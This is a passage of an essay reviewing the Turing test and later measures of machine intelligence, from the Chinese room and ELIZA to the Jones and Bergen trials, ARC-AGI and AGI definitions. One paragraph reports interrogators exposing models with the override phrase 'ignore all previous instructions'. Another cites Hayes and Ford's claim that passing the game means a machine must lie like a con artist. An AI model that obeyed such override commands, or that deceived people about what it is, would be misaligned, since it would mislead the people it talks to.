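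Intuitions about the memorised room are also hard to trust. Suppose the rules were the calculations of a large language model that uses each of a trillion weights once per token. A man doing one multiplication a second would need more than 30,000 years to produce one token. We may learn very little about the whole system from what he understands in that time.

The robot reply is meant to supply the missing connection by putting the computer in a robot with a television camera for eyes and movable arms and legs. Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he returns move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing. As before, he concluded that the whole system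 lacks understanding because the man inside it does. In the robot, however, the symbol for a hamburger can appear because a hamburger is in view, and many philosophers think this kind of causal link is part of what gives a word its meaning.

Searle also considered the reply that a program would understand Chinese if it simulated every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man operating water pipes with a valve for each synapse, and thought that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. On his view, a brain emulation on a digital computer copies the pattern of firing but not what makes the brain understand, so it fails for the same reason as Schank's programs. He found the reply odd coming from AI researchers, because he had thought the whole idea of their work was that one can understand the mind without knowing how the brain works. Block had similar doubts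 about a machine that imitates someone by calculating the movements of all the particles in their body, though Shieber reports that Block later thought these doubts went too far.

Another reply was that people can tell only from behaviour that someone else understands Chinese, which is close to Turing's point about the polite convention. Searle answered that he was asking what understanding is, not how people recognise it. But he conceded that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to suppose that it had a mind, as long as nobody knew more about it. He therefore accepted behaviour as evidence but, unlike Turing, thought that it no longer supports this conclusion once people learn that the machine is running a program.

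### What researchers find inside language models

Block specified how his look-up table machine works, but nobody knows in advance how a large language model arrives at a particular answer. By Shieber's reasoning, the model cannot contain a complete table. A trillion weights of 16 bits each hold 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, or about 2<sup>44</sup>. Even if each reply took only one bit, a table of that size could cover messages of no more than about 44 characters, or nine words. But a model could still store many answers and compute others, like the hybrid that Block described.

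Language models memorize some text. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers got models to repeat passages from their training text word for word. A survey, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), describes a less obvious form, in which a model patches together several passages that partly overlap. The result may not match any one passage, so a search for exact copies could miss it.

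Researchers can also overestimate how much a model has memorised. A common method is to give the model the beginning of a passage and measure how much probability it assigns to the rest. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) points out that the probability may be high just because the words are common. A model can continue "Yours" with "sincerely" without having memorised any particular letter. A better test is to train one model with the passage and another without it, and to count the passage as memorised only if the second model does badly on it. But training a new model for each passage is very expensive.

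Remembering and generalising may support each other. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that the two appear at about the same time early in training and depend on each other. Similarly, a person learning to multiply first memorises a multiplication table.

Tests of behaviour can help to distinguish recall from other ways of producing an answer if the questions are new. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses the fact that players have studied many early positions in great detail, while later positions may be new. Every model tested did worse as the positions moved further from known ones, so the models were relying partly on what they had seen before, though human players also do better in positions they know. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026)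 describes a test that hides one of the options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. Leading commercial models could do this far more often than chance on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, which suggests that they had seen the questions before. A high score on such an exam may therefore reflect what Turing called learning parrot fashion. The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are stronger evidence against simple recall, because nobody had written those proofs before, although a system may have remembered many of the methods it combined.

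Turing's oral examiner could only ask more questions, but researchers can now also examine the calculation itself. Anthropic said it does this because there are limits to what people can learn by talking to a model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of one of Anthropic's Claude models, found small look-up tables that the model uses for addition. One part of the network becomes active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and makes an answer ending in 5 more likely. This resembles the table of single digits in Levesque's Book B, and the model uses it as one step in a longer calculation that also estimates the size of the sum. The model added 36 and 59 correctly, but when researchers asked how, it wrongly described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. An oral examination can therefore be good evidence of whether a witness can do something but poor evidence of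 how. People also misdescribe their own mental processes, so the model's wrong account doesn't show that it wasn't calculating.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), found a different method in three medium-sized models. The models represent each number as a point on a helix, a curve shaped like a spiral staircase, so the number has both a height and a position around a circle. They seem to add by combining the turns, much as one moves the hand of a clock. On a dial with ten marks, for example, a hand that starts at 6 and moves forward 9 marks ends at 5, the last digit of the sum. The AI research company Goodfire found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, also uses its addition mechanism to count months. To find the month six months after August, it turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February.

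These findings count in the models' favour by Block's standard. A procedure that a model learned for numbers and also uses for months is more general than a list of stored replies, though a few cases of simple arithmetic don't show that models handle philosophy or grief in the same way. The findings would not have persuaded Searle, who already assumed that the program in the room could be as elaborate as anyone liked. On his account, a circle of numbers inside a computer is still a pattern of symbols. He objected to calculation as such, so discovering which calculation a model performs can't answer him.

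## The objection that the game measures likeness to humans

Someone who accepts good conversation as evidence of intelligence can still object to Turing's use of a human being as the standard. A machine does well in the imitation game only if it answers as a person would, so an intelligent machine may fail because it is unlike us. An unintelligent machine may also pass, because interrogators are easily misled about who is human.

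Turing raised the first half of this objection himself. A man who tried to pass for a machine, he wrote, "would clearly make a very poor showing", because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Nobody would conclude that the man couldn't think. Likewise, a machine might fail because it thinks very differently from people. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", and replied only that it need not trouble us if somebody does build a machine that plays the game well. That is true, but it doesn't help with a machine that fails, because the interrogator learns only that the machine differs from a person, not whether it is intelligent.

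### Questions that need a human upbringing

The psychologist Robert French thought this problem made the test almost useless. He agreed with Turing that any machine that passed would be intelligent. But in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he argued that only a machine that had experienced the world as people do could pass.

He told a story about a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there can't agree on a definition of flight, so they decide to certify a flying machine only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and jets fail the test, and so would bats and hummingbirds. The philosophers can reply, much as Turing did, that failing proves nothing, but a test that only the local seagulls can pass doesn't tell them much about flight.

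French's interrogator asks what he called subcognitive questions, which reveal the unconscious associations between a person's concepts. People recognise "butter" as a word more quickly if they have just seen "bread". An interrogator could measure such effects in a group of people the day before the game, give both witnesses the same task, and pick as the human whichever one comes closer to the group's average. If someone complains that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence, the interrogator can ask for ratings instead. How plausible, from 0 to 10, is "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear? French expected most people to find the first awful and the second rather cute, because "Flugly" brings "snugly" and "cuddly" to mind. Other questions use ordinary words, such as how good dry leaves are as hiding places, or grand pianos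 as wheelbarrows. His argument runs:

1. People answer such questions using associations they have picked up by living in a human body and a particular culture.
2. Nobody can write all these associations into a program, and a machine that hasn't lived such a life won't have them.
3. Interrogators can't avoid such questions, because questions about analogies, jokes and poetry depend on the same associations.
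4. So only a machine that has lived much as people do could pass.

French defended premise 3 by imagining someone exactly like us except that their eyes are on their knees. Crawling, wearing long trousers and walking down a crowded corridor would all be different for this person, and enough questions would reveal the differences. Typed questions therefore don't separate the physical from the intellectual as sharply as Turing had hoped.

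Premise 2 has held up less well, because a machine could learn human associations from what people write. Turney (2001) used statistics from a very large collection of text to show that a computer without a body could give appropriate answers to subcognitive questions. Large language models learn from far more text, but *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, a paper from August 2026, reports earlier findings that they may struggle to judge how strongly people connect a single word with the senses and with movement. Another study found that further training on some of people's own ratings improved the models substantially.

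French's way of picking the human could also favour a machine. Suppose the group's average rating for "Flugly" as a teddy bear's name is 7. The human witness dislikes the name and gives it 3, while a machine that has learned the average from text gives it 7. French expected 50 to 100 questions to correct for such accidents, but that would work only if the machine's ratings differ from the average more than an individual person's usually do. Someone would have to test that.

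In 2012 French was still convinced that no machine would pass in the foreseeable future. He suggested putting your palms together with the middle fingers folded down and trying to separate each of the other pairs of fingers. The ring fingers won't separate, which a machine without hands can't discover by trying. French (2012) admitted that somebody might have described this on the web, but thought there were thousands of other such facts. He recommended giving up the test and building computers that are useful to talk to without pretending to be human. One of the next great challenges he proposed was a program that proves new theorems worth publishing. AI systems have since done that, and they have passed short versions of the test he thought they would fail.

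### The case that the test harmed AI

Hayes and Ford criticised the game in 1995 both as an experiment and as a goal for research. They objected to the experiment because a machine passes when interrogators fail to find a difference, which may happen because there is none or because nobody asked the right question. Their example came from the version of the game in which a man pretends to be a woman. The linguist Robin Lakoff had found that American women tend to distinguish colours such as crimson and scarlet where men just say "red". An interrogator who knows this has an extra clue, and researchers may always find more, so the game has no natural end.

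They also objected that the game gives no credit for partial success. Whitby's *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* makes the same objection to treating the game as an operational definition. The objection is too strong, because a machine can fool interrogators in any percentage of games, though a higher percentage may not mean more intelligence.

Hayes and Ford thought the game rewarded the wrong skills when treated as a goal. A machine has to convince the interrogator that its human rival is the machine, so it must hide any inhuman talents, keep track of the impression it makes, and lie. They called the result "an artificial con artist". They also complained that people judged useful programs by a standard unrelated to their purpose. Expert systems apply specialists' knowledge in a narrow field, and critics called them "brittle" because they worked only in that field, though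 people don't fault most machines for doing only the job they were built for. In 1994 a writer in *The Atlantic* dismissed traditional AI as a backwater, partly because no program could converse convincingly even on a single subject.

It is harder to show that the test held back research. A 1993 AI textbook did define the field as the attempt to build a system that could reliably pass the test. But according to Gonçalves, the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky never contemplated running practical Turing tests. They took from Turing the more general aim of making machines behave in ways people would call intelligent. The developers of language models have largely done what Hayes and Ford wanted, training their models to do useful work, and the models' ability to pass for human is mostly a by-product. A machine that talks as people do has turned out to be convenient for many kinds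 of work, though Hayes and Ford had expected a truly human-like program to be nearly useless.

### ELIZA and the Loebner Prize

The best-known evidence that people are easily misled comes from ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. In its most famous version, it plays a psychotherapist. It looks for a keyword in what the user types, applies a pattern stored for that word, and swaps words such as "my" and "your" to turn the statement into a question. If it finds no keyword, it prints a stock phrase inviting the user to continue. Some users nevertheless felt that it understood them, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum called his experiment a "striking form of Turing's test".

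The businessman Hugh Loebner turned the idea into an annual contest in 1991. The first winner received $1,500, and Loebner reportedly set aside $100,000 for the first program to pass an unrestricted test. Gonçalves recounts that Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, a program in the style of ELIZA, won the first three contests. In 1995 Minsky publicly urged Loebner to revoke his "stupid prize", but the contests continued into the 2010s.

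Hayes and Ford found that judges mistook programs for people and people for programs. Judges who knew about ELIZA spotted many programs as soon as they noticed a resemblance to it. But some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-constructed paragraphs full of information. One winning program deliberately mistyped words and then corrected them at the speed of a human typist. The contests show that a small trick can help a program and that good writing can count against a person, but none of ELIZA's descendants passed Turing's game.

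Gonçalves replies that Turing did not mean such programs, because he wanted to know whether a machine could *learn* to play the game well. Weizenbaum skipped the learning and wrote the simplest program he could that might appear intelligent. In Gonçalves's reading, Turing expected a machine that had been taught to acquire human fallibility without special coaching. Admitting a machine built only to pass would be like making a physicist check for sabotage before every experiment. Gonçalves also shows that the ELIZA effect would not have surprised Turing, who wrote in 1948 that playing a chess machine felt like "pitting one's wits against something alive".

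The reply defends Turing's research programme well, but it weakens the test. An interrogator can't see whether a witness learned to talk or follows a script. If somebody has to inspect the machine's history before the result counts, then behaviour alone is no longer enough to show intelligence, which is close to what Block argued. The reply is also hard to apply to a language model. The model learns to use language from examples, which fits Turing's hopes, but someone may then instruct it to pose as a particular sort of person.

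### Three witnesses for the machine

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run several trials with language models. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they reported on a public online game in which each interrogator talked to one witness. With the best instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 percent of games, against 22 percent for ELIZA. Real people passed in 66 percent, which means interrogators took them for machines in about a third of games.

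In the later trials, each interrogator questioned a human and a machine at the same time, so they could compare the two directly and knew that exactly one was human. Jones and Bergen released the first results in 2025 and published the full study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at their university in San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, half as interrogator and half as human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations on a split screen and had up to five minutes. The software delayed the machine's messages according to their length so that its speed would not give it away.

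Jones and Bergen tested ELIZA and three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. In the basic instructions, they told the language model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it some recent news and details of the game. A longer set, used with GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, added the persona of a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

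Jones and Bergen report how often interrogators chose the machine as the human. Turing's forecast was about how often an average interrogator would be right, which is 100 percent minus that figure. Hayes and Ford misremembered it as a machine succeeding 70 percent of the time. In fact a machine meets the forecast if it wins only 30 percent of its games. The 1,023 games came out as follows:

| Machine witness | Chosen as human (%) | Interrogator correct (%) | Undergraduates correct (%) | Prolific participants correct (%) |
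|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73 | 27 | 31 | 24 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56 | 44 | 55 | 35 |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic instructions | 38 | 62 | 74 | 53 |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 36 | 64 | 72 | 58 |
| ELIZA | 23 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 21 | 79 | 83 | 75 |

Overall, GPT-4.5 meets Turing's mark of 70 percent even without the persona. The undergraduates identified it slightly too often, at 72 percent, but a two-point margin means little in a sample of only 65 games. The table also shows that the mark is low, since Prolific participants identified ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, only 73 percent of the time.

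Jones and Bergen set a harder standard, that interrogators should do no better than guessing. Both models met it when given the persona, and interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person nearly three times out of four. This answers part of Hayes and Ford's complaint about experiments that detect nothing. Interrogators could tell ELIZA from a person, so the trial could detect a difference. They also detected something about GPT-4.5, but took it as a sign that the machine was the human. A cleverer interrogator might still have asked a more revealing question.

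### What the interrogators went by

In 61 percent of games interrogators made small talk, for instance about the witness's job or day, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12 percent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, like Turing's examples of chess and arithmetic. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies, probably because the models' training text contains many descriptions of them. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a command such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few tried either, and those who did may have been better interrogators.

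Interrogators most often explained their choices by citing the style of a witness's language (27 percent) or the flow of the conversation (23 percent). Some could cite only a feeling. One of the reasons that most often led to a correct answer was that a witness did not know something interrogators expected a machine to know. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed sarcastic or too rude to be an AI.

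Jones and Bergen conclude that the game now tests humanlikeness more than intelligence. More exactly, it tests whether a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human and not their idea of a machine, so a machine can seem more human than real people do. GPT-4.5 was told to play a slangy 19-year-old, and Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well if they had been given the same instructions.

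Their figures support both halves of the objection. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as human twice as often when it had a persona, though the persona can hardly have doubled its intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen gave a narrower explanation, that the models can appear human but are less able to work out what it would take to do so. That is a limitation, but knowing how people judge one another online is a small part of intelligence. ELIZA's result supports the other half of the objection. It did about as well as GPT-4o, which can write programs and explain a poem, so the test was not ranking the two by intelligence.

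Jones and Bergen argue that the models could not have won by superficial tricks alone, because a machine in this game has to appear more human than half of the real people it meets. But a trick that exploits what interrogators expect could still make a machine seem more human than a real person, since nobody had told the real people what interrogators expected. A better reason to think the models used more than tricks is that they also had to reply sensibly to whatever anyone typed, which ELIZA can't do.

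Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argued that Turing's game tests for average human behaviour, including average mistakes. He thought systems such as ChatGPT were unlikely to pass, because their developers want them to be exceptionally good and have little use for mistakes. The results for the models with basic instructions fit this view. Kabbach allowed that developers could train a model to make the right mistakes, but he expected identifying them to be a considerable scientific challenge. However, a description of a persona was enough for a model to pass a five-minute game.

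### Longer games and better interrogators

Interrogators had only five minutes to type to two strangers at once, and the median game had eight messages, too few for French's 50 to 100 rating questions. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third study with 15-minute games and 205 more Prolific participants, bringing the total to 489. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59 percent of games and so were right in 41 percent, still well below Turing's mark. They were right 44 percent of the time about LLaMa with the persona and 83 percent of the time about ELIZA.

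Extra time may have helped a little. Prolific participants identified LLaMa with the persona as the machine in 44 percent of the longer games, compared with 35 percent of the five-minute games. The difference could be chance, and even in the longer games interrogators did no better than guessing. An hour might or might not be enough to expose such a model. In a bet made in 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software designer Mitch Kapor agreed on a trial in which each judge would have two hours with each witness.

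The choice of interrogators matters at least as much. Undergraduates did better than Prolific participants against every machine, perhaps because they could ask a fellow student about campus life. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that they did not reward interrogators for being right, tell them after each round whether they had been, or recruit experts in AI or psychology, and they suggest varying these conditions in future trials. In their 2023 study, people who knew more about language models and had played more games were more accurate, but in the later trials neither made a consistent difference. They also note that interrogators in earlier three-party trials identified older language models more than 90 percent of the time. So the trials establish that a suitably instructed model can pass for human with ordinary people for up to 15 minutes. Turing predicted no more than that, but French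 had a much more searching interrogator in mind.

### How standards shift

Hayes and Ford noticed that people keep changing their minds about which abilities are distinctively human. In the seventeenth century, European scholars were astonished that Blaise Pascal's calculator could do arithmetic. As late as the Second World War, people took rapid mental calculation as a sign of intellectual talent. Now an interrogator who gets a correct answer too quickly suspects a machine. Gonçalves calls one form of this the AI effect. People assume that a task requires intelligence until a machine succeeds at it, and then decide that it doesn't.

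If a program turns out to do a task by looking up stored answers, it is reasonable to conclude that the task was poor evidence of intelligence. But someone who concludes this after every success, without looking at how the machine did it, makes the claim that machines can't think impossible to refute. Critics can avoid this by saying in advance which result would change their minds. Interrogators don't have to, because their job is to use whatever clues work. Those clues change as people get used to machines, so GPT-4.5's score of 73 percent in 2025 depends on that year's interrogators as well as on the model.

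Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century the use of words and "general educated opinion" would have changed enough for people to speak of machines thinking. The wording has largely changed, though somewhat late. Chat programs now display the word "thinking" while they prepare an answer, and few users object. But this is weak evidence about what people believe, because they have long said that a chess computer is thinking about its move without meaning much by it.

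When the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 Americans in 2023, about two thirds thought ChatGPT might have at least some capacity for conscious experience. The survey doesn't test Turing's forecast directly, because a person could believe that a machine thinks but feels nothing. Philosophers and AI researchers still disagree about whether a language model can be said, without qualification, to think.

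## Measures of machine intelligence that do not use imitation

Turing replaced a question about the word "think" with a measurement made by a human interrogator, but in practice interrogators mostly judge how human a witness seems. Later researchers have measured machines without an interrogator, by scoring them on the goals they reach, the puzzles they learn to solve or the abilities they have. Somebody still has to choose the goals, puzzles or abilities, and that is hard to do without some theory of what intelligence is.

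### Reaching goals in every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007) began *Universal Intelligence* with the complaint that "nobody really knows what intelligence is". They collected informal definitions from experts, whereas Turing had refused to take a definition from common usage. They reduced these definitions to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed the result mathematically so that it would apply to machines quite unlike people.

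An agent, in their terms, is anything that chooses actions. An environment answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number. Nobody tells the agent its goal, so it has to work it out from the rewards, as a rat does in a maze. The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Σ denotes a sum over every environment *μ* that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never total more than 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so simple environments count most.

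These weights favour agents that try the simplest explanation first, a principle known as Occam's razor. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues with 58. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests already mark 10 as the right answer.

Suppose only two environments existed, both adapted from their paper and each with two buttons. In the alternating game, the agent earns a reward whenever it presses a different button from last time. The reward is 1/4 on the second press, 1/8 on the third, and so on. In the other game, the agent starts at the bottom of a playground slide. One button lets it rest there and earn 1/32 on the first press, 1/64 on the second, and so on. The other button makes it climb, which earns nothing, but on the next press it slides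 down whichever button it presses and earns 16 times what resting would have earned.

An agent that knows both games but looks only one press ahead alternates perfectly and collects 1/2 in the first game. It never climbs the slide, so it collects only 1/16 there. If the shortest programs for the two games are 3 and 5 bits long (real ones would be longer), its score is

1/8 × 1/2 + 1/32 × 1/16 ≈ 0.064.

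| Agent | Reward, alternating game | Reward, slide | Score if *K* is 3 and 5 | Score if *K* is 6 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one press ahead | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.016 |
| Always presses the "climb" button | 0 | 0.333 | 0.010 | 0.042 |
| Alternates blindly, starting with "climb" | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.073 | 0.049 |

The agent that alternates blindly wins without learning anything, but it would fail in a third game that rewarded pressing the same button twice. This is why the sum has to include every environment. Deep Blue scores very low on the full measure because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter thought that human brains might be so specialised for human senses that people would not score much higher than some learning programs.

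The main difficulty is that nobody can calculate the measure. To be certain of *K*, one would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those may run for ever without anyone being able to prove it. Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, not a test. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no regularities, even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If mathematicians instead defined randomness as passing a fixed set of tests, anyone could construct a regular sequence that passed them. This is a good argument against letting a test be the definition, but it leaves researchers without a score they can calculate. Legg and Veness (2011) developed a prototype test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but conceded that building a practical one from the definition "is not straightforward".

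The score also depends on the language in which the programs are written, which Legg and Hutter describe as a choice of reference machine. The last column of the table shows what might happen on a different machine, where the slide has the shorter program. The agent that looks one press ahead drops from well above the agent that always climbs to well below it. Legg and Hutter admitted that rankings can change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents on any simple reference machine. In 2015, however, Hutter and Jan Leike proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a sufficiently contrived machine can make the rankings "entirely subjective". Someone therefore has to decide which reference machines are natural, and there is no agreed way to do that.

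Others object to giving simple environments more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Preferring simple explanations is sensible, but it doesn't follow that simple environments matter most. The measure therefore needs no theory of brains or people, but it depends on a theory of computation and a debatable assumption about which problems should count.

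### Learning from a few examples

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, thought that performance was the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can buy almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Very roughly,

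intelligence = difficulty of what the system learns to do / (built-in knowledge + experience)

averaged over many tasks. If two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten games and the other after ten million, the one who needed ten is the more intelligent. Chollet's full formula measures all three quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it either.

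Chollet therefore produced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, in which the same hidden rule turns one grid into the other, for example by filling every closed shape with yellow. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet tried to keep the denominator of his formula constant by giving everyone the same few examples and using only knowledge nearly all people share, such as what an object is and how to count. He took his list of this shared knowledge from psychologists' research on infants, so the test does draw on a theory of natural intelligence.

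Models now solve nearly all of the original puzzles. The successor, ARC-AGI-2, remained hard for them until late 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won that year's contest with 91.25 percent on hidden puzzles, up from the previous winner's 24.03 percent, and that three other teams also passed 85 percent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model independently wrote and tested programs to transform the grids, and another process inspected their solutions and revised the answers.

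ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games that come without instructions or a stated goal. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the score for each level a system completes is

(actions a person needed / actions the system took)<sup>2</sup>

with a cap of 115 percent. If a person needs 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25 percent and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. A very low score can therefore mean that a system finished the games clumsily, as well as that it never finished them.

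Scores stayed near zero through the spring, when GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. They then rose quickly. The table's figures for March and July come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, those for September from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and those for December from Faisal.

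| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up (%) | Developer's own memory features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51 | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78 | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its developer's features also let it keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large effect for GPT-5.6. Zeng and colleagues got about 99 percent on the public games by having existing models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened in play. None of these methods changed the models' weights.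 Chollet's definition concerns a *system*, so it is fair to count the surrounding software, but the score then measures the model and the software together.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines, but it found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. This is strong evidence that the model can learn an unfamiliar game from little experience *of that game*. But the score excludes everything the model learned in training, which Chollet's formula would count as experience or built-in knowledge. It also excludes the cost of computing. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted.

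ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has reached AGI, and it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. Its designers look for tasks that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes as "easy for humans, hard for AI". This is a good way to find what models still lack, but it also makes a low score on a new version weak evidence of a model's general abilities. The next version, planned for early 2027, is about inventing new ideas. These tests compare machines with human performance instead of relying on human judges as Turing's game did, but it is still hard to say which result would be enough.

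### Categories from psychology

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". Like those who want to copy the brain, they start from humans as the only existing example of general intelligence, but they use psychological tests as their guide instead of the brain's neurons.

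Their categories come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. For over a century psychologists have given people many different tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people do well. They treat each group as a sign of one underlying ability. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten abilities, gave each a tenth of the marks, and adapted tasks from human tests:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
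|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for these two models, though much stronger ones had come out. Their definition lists tasks that anyone can try on a model by hand. They did not intend it as an automatic test, so newer models get scores only if somebody tests them.

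The totals depend heavily on how one combines the marks. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together made up half the total, GPT-5 would score 68. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead penalises weak spots. GPT-4 got full marks in four of the five parts of general knowledge and none in the fifth, culture. Its ordinary average is 80 percent, but its geometric mean, which multiplies the marks together before taking a root, is almost zero. Averaged over a range of such rules, GPT-5's overall score drops to about 24 percent. No experiment can show which rule is right, because the choice depends on whether one thinks great strength in one area can make up for great weakness in another.

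*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes the theory from the choices made in turning it into a test. Psychologists developed the theory without AI in mind, so nobody can accuse them of designing it to favour or disadvantage machines. But people who were thinking about AI chose the tasks, the scoring weights and the pass mark, and they should disclose those choices. The theory may also fit machines badly, because machines' abilities need not correlate as people's do. For example, GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories because a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Models playing ARC-AGI-3 got round much of this limitation by keeping notes, so someone has to decide whether notes count as memory.

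An earlier scheme from Google DeepMind researchers compared AI with skilled people. As Todd summarises it in *Do we already have AGI?*, a "competent" AGI does better than half of them at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an "expert" one does better than 90 percent. In March 2026 the company published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a cognitive framework based on psychology and neuroscience. It names ten abilities: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. Researchers are to give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults, and report a profile showing where each system falls among the people. Good tests did not exist for several of the abilities, so DeepMind invited outsiders to build them.

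The two lists only partly overlap. DeepMind's has separate headings for attention and social cognition, while Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the marks and put mathematics on the same level as memory. Both groups could fairly say they were following the science, which suggests that scientists have not yet settled what the parts of intelligence are. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), most of the debate over general intelligence in AI has made little reference to the study of human intelligence.

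### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

Most published scores come from benchmarks designed with much less thought. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues, in *Measuring What Matters*, had 29 expert reviewers examine the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but didn't define it clearly. Only 16 percent of the papers used statistical tests when comparing models. If one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and another gets 65, the gap could easily be due to chance.

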